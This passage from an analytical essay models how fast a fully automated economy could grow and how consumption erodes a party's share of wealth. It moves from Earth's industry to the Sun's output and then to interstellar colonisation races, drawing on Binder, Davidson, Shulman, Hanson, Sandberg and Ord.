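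Governments could also slow or forbid the building of robot factories. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assess nine objections to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times as fast, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and don't find them decisive. Binder expects rules to delay growth but not prevent it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer and more powerful than those that banned them. A small start would be enough, since in one of Binder's simpler models, investing 0.1% of GDP in self-reproducing factories doubles total output in about twelve years.

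This guess about politics is plausible but much less certain than the calculations about steel. Regulation can also lengthen every doubling without banning anything. Binder's fastest estimates leave out the time builders now spend waiting for permits. If permits added two years to each large project, growth would be much slower than one doubling every few months.

Denain and Ho raise a different objection, that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how hard it would be to build particular things, such as nanotechnology or a swarm of collectors around the Sun. They know of only one public work that combines a detailed engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's study of solar power. They conclude that very few people have tried to find out how long such technologies would take, not that the technologies would take a long time.

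### Thirteen and 44 doublings in years

The table converts each rate into years, assuming that it never changes.

| Rate of growth | Doubling time | 13 doublings | 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use in 2025 (1.7% a year) | 41 years | 535 years | 1,810 years |
| US output per hour (2.1% a year) | 33 years | 435 years | 1,470 years |
| One doubling every 30 years | 30 years | 390 years | 1,320 years |
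| Median US growth forecast (2.5% a year) | 28 years | 365 years | 1,235 years |
| Moll and Imas's baseline (4.7% a year) | 15 years | 195 years | 665 years |
| Highest forecasts from AI insiders (30% a year) | 2.6 years | 34 years | 116 years |
| Binder, with consumption | 2.2 years | 28 years | 95 years |
| Binder, with full reinvestment | 1.2 years | 15 years | 52 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
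| Binder, with better use of known methods | 4 to 8 months | 4.5 to 9 years | 15 to 30 years |
| Binder's upper limit for solar power | 10 days to a month | 4 to 13 months | 1.2 to 3.7 years |

In the rows for a fully automated economy, time starts when machines can do all the work, and nobody knows when that will be. The wait changes the date when growth ends but hardly affects the number of doublings left, since twenty years of growth at 2% a year would use up only a little over half a doubling.

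A constant doubling time is unlikely even on Earth. The first doublings would be slow while industry retooled, and the next ones might be faster as production methods improved. After that, growth would run into shortages of land and materials, and waste heat. If an economy doubled every year, its solar panels would take only two years to go from covering a quarter of the world's land to covering all of it, though growth would probably slow well before then.

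The assumption is least believable for the move into space. After the Earth's sunlight is in use, 31 of the 44 doublings still remain, and all of Binder's growth rates come from industries on the ground. No input-output table lists the inputs for smelting metal on Mercury or making chips from asteroid rock. Industry in space would also have to start small. Suppose growth on Earth stops after 13 doublings, and only then do people launch a space industry a millionth the size of the Earth's economy. That industry would need 20 doublings to match the Earth's economy. At 1.2 years per doubling, the total economy would grow very little for about two decades, and reaching the Sun's full output would take 75 years instead of 52. Builders could avoid most of the delay by starting while the Earth's economy was still growing.

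Distance would slow growth mainly at the beginning. The most fuel-efficient route from the Earth to Mercury's orbit takes about three and a half months, which is a serious delay if every machine has to make the trip but a minor one once factories there can make their own parts. Solar power also works better in space. Sunlight in space near the Earth is about seven times as strong as the day-and-night average at a sunny site on the ground, and panels in constant sunlight don't need batteries. A self-sufficient space industry might therefore double faster than the industry on Earth that launched it.

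## Does faster growth make the loss smaller or larger?

Faster growth makes the loss smaller if the consumer spends a fixed fraction of its wealth, but makes no difference if it spends a fixed fraction of its income. In the first case, its share ratio falls by the same proportion every year, so it loses less when doublings take fewer years. In the second, the ratio falls by the same proportion in every doubling, however long the doubling takes.

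Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years for an automated economy that reinvests everything. At that rate, the 44 doublings would take 53 years, compared with 1,320 years if each doubling took 30 years.

If the consumer spends 10% of its income, its share ratio after 44 doublings is 2^(−0.1 × 44), or 4.7%, of its starting value. A consumer that began with 99% of all wealth ends with 82% in either economy, because in the fast one it loses share 25 times as quickly but for a twenty-fifth of the time.

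If the consumer instead spends 1% of its wealth each year, the fraction of its starting ratio left after T years is e^(−0.01T):

44 doublings of 1.2 years: e^(−0.01 × 52.8) = 0.59

44 doublings of 30 years: e^(−0.01 × 1,320) = 0.0000019

The heavier consumer keeps 59% of its starting wealth ratio if wealth doubles every 1.2 years, but about two millionths if it doubles every 30 years. In the slower economy, capital earns 2.3% a year, so spending 1% of wealth each year uses up 43% of income. In the faster one, capital earns 58% a year, and the same spending uses up 1.7% of income.

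These figures count doublings of the saver's wealth. If the Sun's output limits the two parties' combined wealth, the saver's wealth doubles almost 45 times in the fast economy and nearly 51 times in the slow one. The estimate of the heavier consumer's final share hardly changes for the fast economy, but for the slow one it falls to about a quarter of a millionth.

The table gives the final share of a consumer that starts with 99%, again counting the saver's doublings.

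| Consumption rule | 44 doublings in 53 years | 44 doublings in 1,320 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of income | 82% | 82% |
| 1% of wealth a year | 98% | 0.02% |
| A fixed sum every year, equal to 1% of starting wealth | 99% | 98% |
| Ramsey's plan, with h at 1.35 and impatience of 1% a year | 2% | 0.0002% |

The last row describes someone who follows Ramsey's plan for saving, where h measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Fast growth removes most of the loss caused by impatience but none of the loss that comes with each doubling. Even with no impatience, this person would end with only about 4%. Faster growth therefore helps most when spending doesn't rise with the rate of return.

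Keeping spending at 1% of wealth would take little self-denial in the fast economy, because the consumer's spending would grow almost as fast as its wealth. After ten years, the consumer would be spending about 290 times as much as at the start. But a consumer with an h well above 1 would spend a large part of the extra income.

American foundations, with their 5% payout rule, would gain the most from faster growth. In the slow economy, a foundation paying out 5% a year would spend more than twice its income and dwindle to nothing. In the fast one, it would still have 7% of its starting ratio after 44 doublings. The ratio also falls in the years before fast growth begins. A consumer that spends 1% of its wealth a year would lose 18% of its ratio during a 20-year wait, compared with 41% over the 53 years of fast growth.

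### Less time to wait, and less time to react

A party can avoid erosion of its share by reinvesting everything until growth ends and consuming only after that. If growth lasts 1,320 years, 44 generations would have to keep to the plan. If each had a 5% chance of abandoning it, the chance that none did would be about 10%. If growth lasts 53 years, the plan spans less than two generations, and some of the people who made it would live to enjoy the result.

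Impatience also matters less over the shorter period. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year values satisfaction 53 years from now at 59% of the same satisfaction today, but satisfaction 1,320 years from now at only about two millionths of it.

The party can also cover its living costs while it waits by setting aside a fund for them and reinvesting all the income from the rest of its wealth. To cover fixed costs forever, the fund must hold 43 years' worth of them at a return of 2.3% a year, but only 21 months' worth at 58%.

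Faster growth gives a consumer less time to change course. Suppose a consumer starts with 99% of wealth, spends half its income, and notices the problem only when its share has fallen to 90%. That takes about seven doublings, or 208 years in the slow economy and eight in the fast one. If the consumer then needs ten years to change its laws or habits, its share falls to 89% in the slow economy and 33% in the fast one.

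If the heavier consumer and the saver earn equal returns, the consumer can't regain its lost share by saving, because the saver already reinvests everything. The consumer can at most keep its share from falling further.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that very fast progress would bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that people can't leave all of them to future AI systems. How much to save is one of the easier decisions to make in advance, because an owner can write a reinvestment rule into a trust years before growth speeds up. It is harder to persuade people to do this while their share still looks safe.

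A household that is late could lose more than the formula implies. In Maresca's model, households compete for the income from AI labour, and the income each one gets may not be proportional to its wealth on the day AI takes over. An exponent sets how strongly wealth counts. If it is 1, a household with half its neighbour's wealth gets half as much AI labour. If it is 2, the household gets a quarter as much, and if it is 4, a sixteenth. Maresca thinks the exponent may be well above 1 but does not measure it in the paper.

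### When a larger party grows faster

So far both parties have earned the same return whatever their size. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson considers what happens if growth speeds up as a country gets bigger. Once machines can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which it can't do at will today. Those workers produce more output, which can be turned into still more workers.

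Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains why this would make growth accelerate. With fixed technology, twice as many workers and factories produce twice as much. But a larger economy also makes more discoveries, so its output more than doubles. If machines and research can both grow in line with output, each round of reinvestment raises output by a larger proportion than the last. Epoch AI considers this strong evidence but not conclusive, because other bottlenecks may also limit how fast economies grow.

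Davidson uses the simplest equation of this kind, in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y. With k as a constant and s as the fraction of output that the country reinvests, the equation is

dY/dt = s × k × Y²

Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating from a starting output Y0 gives

1/Y0 − 1/Y = s × k × t, or Y = Y0 / (1 − s × k × Y0 × t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(s × k × Y0), when output would be infinite. A real economy would reach a physical limit shortly before then.

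Suppose two countries start with the same output, Y0, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests 90%. The first country's output goes to infinity when k × Y0 × t reaches 1. At that moment the second country's output is Y0/(1 − 0.9), so it has grown only tenfold. A country that reinvested half would have doubled its output.

When the full reinvestor has grown by a factor G, the other country's output as a fraction of the full reinvestor's is

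1 / (1 − c + cG)

where c is now the fraction of output it consumes. The constant k has dropped out, so as long as the starts are equal, the loss again depends on how far the saver has grown and not on how long that took. But the loss is much larger than before.

| Doublings of the full reinvestor | Other party's size relative to it, with a common return | Other party's size relative to it, if growth depends on own size |
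|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 3 | 81% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 13 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 5% | Less than a trillionth |

After one doubling, the two cases look almost the same. After that, the full reinvestor is larger and so earns a higher return, which makes it larger still.

When the two start with unequal amounts, the same equation can favour the heavier consumer. Suppose the consumer starts with 99 units and reinvests half, while the saver starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything. The consumer's initial growth rate is 0.5 × 99 × k, or 49.5k, and the saver's is k. By the time the consumer's output diverges, the saver has grown by about 2%. If both earned the same return, the consumer's share would have fallen to 52% after the saver had doubled 13 times.

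Whoever has the larger product of starting size and fraction reinvested gains share. A consumer that starts twice as large as a saver who reinvests everything can reinvest half its output and keep exactly its 2-to-1 lead. A consumer that starts with 99% of the wealth could spend almost 99% of its output and still increase its share.

### How strongly does growth depend on size?

Acceleration may be weaker than Davidson's equation assumes. A more general version is

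dY/dt = s × k × Y^(1+B)

where B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Davidson's case is B = 1, and a common return is B = 0. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

With B at 0.55, the country that reinvests 90% grows about 66-fold, rather than tenfold, before the output of an equal-sized full reinvestor goes to infinity. A consumer that starts with 99% of the wealth pulls away from the saver as long as it reinvests more than about 8%. But if B were below about 0.15, a 99% owner that reinvested half would eventually fall behind. Heavy consumption is therefore safe for the larger party only if growth depends fairly strongly on size.

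The historical estimates are hard to apply to the future. Roodman's model predicts infinite world output in a median year of 2047, which Roodman acknowledges is physically impossible. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries rather than accelerating.

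There is also disagreement over whether B is as high as 1. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* discusses a paper that tested and rejected the idea that growth has been proportional to size. Roodman replied that growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. That is a fair answer on whether growth accelerates, but the exact value of B matters a good deal to a heavy consumer.

A more serious problem is that these estimates describe the whole world, so they can't show whether a country grows faster because it is large or because the world is large. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) separates the two by comparing regions that had been isolated. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and largely from one another. If growth depends on a region's own size, the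 largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus restored contact.

By around 1500, the larger regions were ahead of the smaller ones in population density or technology. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to mainland Australia's, but its people had neither the boomerang nor the spear-thrower. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out. The chance of the four surviving regions ranking in order of size at random is 1 in 24.

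The evidence is suggestive but comes from very few cases. When Kremer chose a value that made the model match the Old World, its prediction for the Americas was about six times too low. Differences in land and local history could also explain part of the ranking.

Kremer found this pattern only among regions with no contact. If technology can spread, even after a very long delay, a larger population doesn't guarantee faster growth. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but grew rich by using inventions from around the world.

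### Trade makes the parties grow together

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If they trade freely, each one's growth depends on the size of their combined economy. For two parties with outputs Y1 and Y2, the equation for party 1 becomes

dY1/dt = s1 × k × (Y1 + Y2) × Y1

and party 2 has the matching equation. The saver's growth rate is then k × (Y1 + Y2), and the consumer's is (1 − c) times that. This is the same relationship as with a common return, so the original formula holds again. The combined economy may accelerate as violently as it likes, and each doubling of the saver's wealth still costs the consumer the same proportion of its ratio. The consumer that starts with 99% and spends half goes back to losing share.

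Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share above 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

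A bloc that large might still break up. If 100 people each own 1% of the economy, 51 of them could stop trading with the other 49 and leave them behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a government able to stop members from leaving, could prevent such a split.

Davidson also considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would undo 1.6 doublings, which is less than two years of growth in an economy that doubles every year. A country with more than half of world output might accept such a loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms. Davidson is therefore not convinced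 by the objection, though his threefold figure is an illustration and the real loss could be much larger.

Trade can narrow the differences further. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models countries that save different amounts and export different goods. When one country builds capital faster than the rest, it has more of its own goods to sell, and their price falls. Its return on capital then drops, while other countries' returns rise because their exports are relatively scarcer. In the long run, every country grows at the same rate, so the heavier saver ends up richer than the others, but its income stops rising relative to theirs.

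For example, suppose the world economy grows at 2% a year, exports make up 30% of each country's income, and a 1% fall in a country's export prices raises demand for its goods by 2%. By Acemoglu and Ventura's equations, a country that spends 2% of its wealth each year settles at about 38% of the income of an otherwise identical country that spends 1%, and falls no further behind. They also find signs of the price effect in real data. Export prices fell by about 0.6 points relative to import prices in countries that grew one percentage point faster, with technology and similar factors held constant.

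This depends on two conditions that may not hold for a heavy consumer and a saver in an automated economy. First, nobody in the model can own capital abroad. If savers can invest wherever returns are highest, falling returns at home won't hold them back. Second, the goods must differ from one country to another. Electricity and computing are much the same whoever produces them, so a party that owned more solar farms would not have to accept a lower price than its rivals.

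### Technology spreads, but perhaps too slowly

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. A leading country has to make discoveries that other countries can then copy, as Japan and China did during the 20th century. Howitt's *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences* reaches a similar result to Acemoglu and Ventura's without relying on trade in goods. In Howitt's model, technology transfer makes all countries that do research grow at the same rate in the long run, so a country that invests more gains a permanent lead but not a growing one. Countries that do no research stagnate.

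Poor countries have often been slow to catch up. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses why catch-up growth could end after full automation.

The speed of growth matters because copying takes time. If the follower uses the leader's technology after a delay of L years, and the economy doubles every D years, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). A five-year delay gives the leader a 12% lead when doublings take 30 years and an 18-fold lead when they take 1.2 years. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson gives the example of a leader that is 50% larger than its rival, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years and the leader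 is still 14 years ahead, it will be ahead by seven doublings, making it 128 times as large as its rival.

The gap between the leader and the follower widens only while growth is accelerating. Once the doubling time is constant, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader also stays behind by a fixed ratio. When technology reaches its limits, the follower can catch up completely, unless the leader has used its advantage to claim resources nobody else owned.

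The delay might shrink as growth speeds up. In the comments on the Forethought essay, one reader argued that people would take as long as ever to reverse-engineer a foreign product, even if the leader was progressing 100 times faster than today. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with inventing. The reader answered that followers six months behind at the critical moment would have much worse AI. Davidson conceded that such a gap might be equivalent to the leader having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow. But he expected followers to get equally good AI once software progress levelled off, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come.

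A large enough technological lead could outweigh both small size and any difference in saving, letting a small party overtake everyone else. Davidson imagines a company with the only advanced AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, against about $400 trillion elsewhere. To overtake the rest within nine months, its capital would have to double every month. He first called this plausible but unlikely. After discussing it, he found it more plausible, though he would still bet against it.

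Overall, Davidson finds the argument from accelerating growth "pretty strong", especially for a trading bloc, but thinks it may fail because technology spreads. He expects a lot of technology to spread by default, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States and competing AI firms would want to sell to them. A leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop those sales. He thinks the most likely effort of this kind is the United States and its allies extending their controls on AI chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind.

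Within one economy, it is more natural to assume that all owners earn the same rate of return. They can buy shares in the same firms and hire the same AI systems, so owners don't earn a higher return just by being large. The assumption would fail if a saver kept its best technology to itself, or if only the largest owners had access to the best investments.

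## What changes when expansion is limited by the speed of light?

Once an economy uses all the energy of its own star, it can keep growing only by reaching other stars, and nothing travels faster than light. Suppose settlers spread out in every direction at a fixed speed v. After t years they hold a sphere of radius vt. If stars are evenly spread, the settlers' resources are proportional to its volume:

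V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The volume grows by 4πv³t² a year, which is a growth rate of 3/t when divided by the total volume V. The speed v cancels out, so territory grows by the same percentage at any given date however fast the settlers travel, although faster settlers hold more of it. The time d needed to double satisfies (t + d)³ = 2t³, so d is about 0.26t. After 100 years, the settlers' territory grows at 3% a year and takes another 26 years to double. After 10,000 years, it grows at 0.03% a year and takes another 2,600 years to double.

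When territory grows cubically, its growth rate keeps falling, so a party that spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year eventually shrinks. By year 300, the growth rate has fallen to 1% a year. From then on, a party that sold or used up 1% of its holdings each year would shrink, even if it received new territory in proportion to its holdings. Between years 300 and 3,000, total territory would grow a thousandfold, but the ratio of this party's holdings to a full saver's would fall to about two trillionths of its starting value. A party could avoid this by keeping its stars and consuming only their light.

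Matter is spread less evenly through space than the formula assumes. The Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light-years thick, so settlers who had filled its thickness could spread only sideways, and their growth rate would fall to 2/t. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a study of how far anyone could ever travel or see, says that cosmologists often treat matter as evenly spread only over distances above about 300 million light-years.

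### When exponential growth would end

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. Settlers expanding at half the speed of light would therefore reach about 0.002t³ systems within t years.

If the economy doubles every 1.2 years, as Binder estimates it would under full automation, exponential growth ends almost as soon as the economy uses all of the Sun's output. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so the trip takes more than eight years. To keep doubling during that time, the economy would need the output of 128 Suns before it settled one new star.

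An economy that doubles every 30 years can keep growing exponentially for longer. It needs the output of 2^(t/30) Suns t years after filling the Solar System, which doesn't exceed 0.002t³ until about year 550, after another 18 doublings. Exponential growth therefore ends after about 44 doublings from today's energy use in the fast economy and about 62 in the slow one.

Ord estimates that all the galaxies within reach emit about 10^20 times the Sun's output in starlight, so growth beyond the Solar System could add another 66 doublings.

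### Who gets the new territory?

Slower growth alone does not protect a heavy consumer. Suppose parties bid for each newly reached star with whatever income they haven't spent. Relative to its wealth, a consumer that spends a fraction c of its income can bid only (1 − c) times as much as a full saver, so it loses as much share with each doubling as it did in exponential growth.

The consumer that started with 99% of the wealth and spent a tenth of its income still had 82% after 44 doublings, but it would have between 4% and 5% after another 66 doublings. The speed of light spreads the loss over billions of years but doesn't prevent it.

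The result changes if each star goes to whoever gets there first. A probe's arrival time depends on when it leaves and how fast it travels, and its owner's spending at home after launch doesn't slow it down. If two parties divide up the destinations and launch at the same time and speed, the division stays the same through all 66 doublings, however much each spends at home.

Reinvestment still matters before launch, because someone has to pay for the probes. It also matters wherever a probe stops to build more probes. The heavier consumer's losses therefore depend largely on how many such stops the journey requires.

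### Shulman: expand first, consume later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people whose lives go well, and the Locusts care only about spreading quickly. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost as well as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use their resources to support good lives.

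Both civilisations would send probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. Each probe would need an AI, star charts and a vast technical library. The Eudaimonians' instructions for what to do after the expansion might add a billionth to this data, or their probes could carry only an order to obey later messages. Since engines, shielding and factory equipment probably weigh far more than the data, Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would affect the probes' progress much more than the extra instructions.

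Over an unlimited distance, even this tiny handicap would let the Locusts eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them. If two civilisations start d light-years apart and one is slower by a small fraction e, the faster one finishes surrounding the slower one at a distance of about d/e light-years. For a gap of ten light-years and a handicap of one trillionth, that distance is ten trillion light-years.

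But probes can't go that far, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord calculates that even light leaving today can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Shulman's guess of a trillionth, since a handicap of a two-billionth would also be too small for the Locusts to complete the encirclement.

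The distance limit assumes that dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, behaves roughly as the standard model of cosmology says. Ord notes that the limit could change or disappear if dark energy is substantially different. Even then, the Locusts would need at least ten trillion years to surround a rival with a handicap of one part in a trillion.

Shulman also considered whether the Locusts could gain by wasting resources. They might dismantle solar systems to make one probe slightly faster, or use clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that guide probes at the frontier. The Eudaimonians would copy any such project that gained more resources than it used up. These projects would stop being useful as unclaimed territory ran out, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn up the last systems they reached.

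The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier modelled this kind of race, agreed in a comment that a patient civilisation could keep a large part of the territory. But it would first have to compete as hard as everyone else, and use a system for its own purposes only when that system could no longer help at the frontier. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

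### Could the plan change on the way?

Another commenter worried that copying errors might produce probes that had lost the Eudaimonians' aims and spread faster without them. Shulman answered that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors much better than living things can. If each of three stored copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion.

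That protects stored instructions against random damage, but it doesn't stop an intelligent probe from reinterpreting them or a later generation from ignoring them. Ord lists such changes in values among the main risks for a civilisation that lasts billions of years.

Natural selection would act only weakly against the Eudaimonians' plan. A probe that abandoned its plans for later would travel at most a trillionth faster, while one that began consuming early would fall behind immediately. Ordinary drift is a bigger danger, and it grows with the number of generations. If each generation has a 1% chance of abandoning the plan, 98% of lineages still follow it after two generations, but only about 0.004% do after a thousand.

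### Hanson's frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a race among colonists that needs a great many generations. Colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there, and launch seeds towards new oases. The first to arrive owns the oasis. Colonists have different aims, and nobody can make distant colonies follow a common plan. Over time, the colonists at the leading edge come to be those who move fastest on average, counting both travel and building time.

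Colonists at the leading edge keep leaving sooner or aiming further until, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. If two survived on average, the oasis's owners could leave a little sooner or aim a little further and still maintain their numbers, and anyone who did so would pull ahead.

They also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If seeds face a constant risk per light-year and only one in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk lets one in a million survive. A million tougher seeds then yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

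In such a race, even moderate consumption at each stop is a serious disadvantage. Suppose colonists spend ten years building at each star and then 100 years travelling 50 light-years to the next. If they consume a tenth of what they could reinvest, they need about eleven years to build up the same resources, and their advance slows by 1%. After 100,000 light-years, they are about 2,200 years behind colonists who consumed nothing. If a rival 1% faster had started ten light-years away, they would be surrounded within about a thousand light-years of travel.

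In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects frontier colonists to devote little to luxuries and to ignore the long-term effects their building has on the places they leave. Those who fell behind would mostly try to catch up, though they would have to settle for poorer oases and travel more slowly. Colonists could find value and happiness in such lives, but few resources would go to the kind of life the Eudaimonians have in mind.

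Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. One assumption is that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in a single trip. If seeds can travel much further, there are far fewer generations in which colonists could change their aims or lose time by consuming.

### How much territory, and at what price?

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that probes could travel directly from the Solar System to every reachable galaxy. In each galaxy, a probe would build a factory and launch more probes to nearby stars. Two or three generations would be enough to reach almost every star. They contrast this with Hanson's model and say that so few generations leave colonists much less opportunity to evolve towards wasteful haste.

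Their preferred probe carries a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. They also consider a 500-ton replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980. Launchers in space would accelerate the probes, using power from solar collectors around the Sun. The table shows how long the Sun would take to supply the energy, assuming that collectors surround it completely and turn a third of its light into usable power, and that the launchers waste half of that power.

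| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power the launch, 30-gram replicators | Time to power the launch, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The fastest probes don't take the most energy to launch, because the probes in each row use a different rocket to brake. Those travelling at 80% of the speed of light brake with nuclear fusion and weigh 15 tonnes, while those travelling at 99% brake with antimatter and weigh 5 kg.

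With the small replicators, the launch takes six hours of the Sun's output, which is less than 0.07% of a year's worth. A civilisation that used 99.9% of the Sun's output for other things could still power the launch within a year. With 500-ton replicators, the same civilisation would need millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest aiming for clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred to a thousand.

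Dust is the weakest part of their case. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing a little over a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy to get one through. They warn that if there were ten times as many large grains, reaching beyond the Milky Way's nearest neighbours would become problematic. By their formula, each galaxy would then need hundreds of trillions of probes at 99% of light speed. But dust limits speed more than it limits expansion, because at 80% of light speed each galaxy would need no more than about a thousand probes, and the launch would take about four months of the Sun's output instead of six hours.

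Ord counts about 20 billion reachable galaxies, partly because he uses a newer estimate of the total number of galaxies. He also considers probes that stop along the way to regain the speed they gradually lose, relative to the galaxies they pass, as space expands. Sandberg reports that for a probe launched at half the speed of light, stopping every billion years extends its range by 86%.

A probe's range is proportional to its speed, and the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its range, so probes that sustain 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as light can. If a civilisation consumed so much that its probes were 10% slower, it would lose 27% of the territory it could otherwise reach, even with no rivals.

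Delay matters much less. Ord calculates that about three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year, or one five-billionth of the reachable total. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02%, and a billion years about 20%. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that this relative loss is what matters, so humanity has no reason to rush. By the same figures, an economy that took 1,320 years instead of 53 to complete its 44 doublings would lose only about a four-millionth of the reachable galaxies.

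### Two groups leaving from the same star

A group loses far more by delaying when it has a rival. Sandberg considers two groups from the same species that both want the whole universe. In the simplest case, the richer group wins everything by sending a probe to every destination the poorer group has chosen and using its extra energy to make its probes faster.

Extra energy adds less and less speed, however. If a group can convert matter entirely into energy, and uses a fraction f of its resources to build probes and the rest to accelerate them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. With half the resources used for acceleration, the probes reach 87% of light speed, and with 90% they reach 99.5%. Above some speed, dust and radiation make travel too dangerous. Once both groups reach that limit, the richer one can only send more probes and hope that one gets through first.

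The consumer's earlier spending reduces its launch budget. Suppose the consumer starts with 99% of all wealth and both groups launch when the Solar System is full, after the whole economy has doubled 44 times. The consumer then has the larger budget only if it has spent less than about 13% of its income. If speed decides every race, spending slightly more than that could leave it with nothing beyond the Solar System. If both groups have reached the speed limit and victory depends on the number of probes, the consumer can expect a share of territory roughly proportional to its budget. That share would be 77% if it had spent a tenth of its income and 8% if it had spent a fifth.

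A consumer that saw this coming might launch early, while it was still the richer party. Ten doublings before the Solar System was full, the launch at 80% of light speed would take all of the economy's energy for about eight months. But a later, faster probe could overtake an early one. Sandberg gives the condition for a delay to be worthwhile:

L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > delay

Here L is the distance, v1 the speed available now and v2 the speed available later. Over 1,000 light-years, a probe at 80% of light speed can leave almost 750 years after one at 50% and still arrive first. Over a billion light-years, at close to light speed, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Early probes are therefore safe from being overtaken only if they already travel about as fast as probes ever will.

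Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about timing. In his model, if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists shouldn't leave home in large numbers until growth there begins to slow, at about the time exponential growth ends. Until then, reinvesting resources at home allows a stronger launch later.

A poorer saver also has a way to catch up. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, where they arrive after 240 years. The second group's probes would take 361 years if sent directly. But if the second group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least seven years and no more than 40. The first group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself, so Sandberg calls its choice a major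 strategic mistake.

This strategy wouldn't use up much of the universe. Sandberg finds that reaching the maximum useful speed takes a tiny amount of resources compared with the territory the probes can reach. The exception is a race at the speed limit, where each group could keep adding probes to improve its chance of winning.

### Consumption before launch and behind the frontier

If the parties start from different stars, the cost of a late launch is easy to calculate. Suppose they are d light-years apart and travel at the same speed v, a fraction of light speed, but one launches T years later. The later party reaches a distant star first only if that star is at least vT light-years closer to it than to its rival. Far away, that leaves the later party with a fraction

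(1 − vT/d)/2

of the territory, or nothing if vT is larger than d. The next table assumes that both parties travel at half the speed of light and that neither can take a star from the other.

| Delay from consuming before launch | Loss with no rival | Share against a rival 10 light-years away | Share against a rival 1,000 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 48% | 50% |
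| 10 years | 1 part in 500 million | 25% | 50% |
| 20 years | 1 part in 250 million | Nothing | 49.5% |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5 million | Nothing | 25% |
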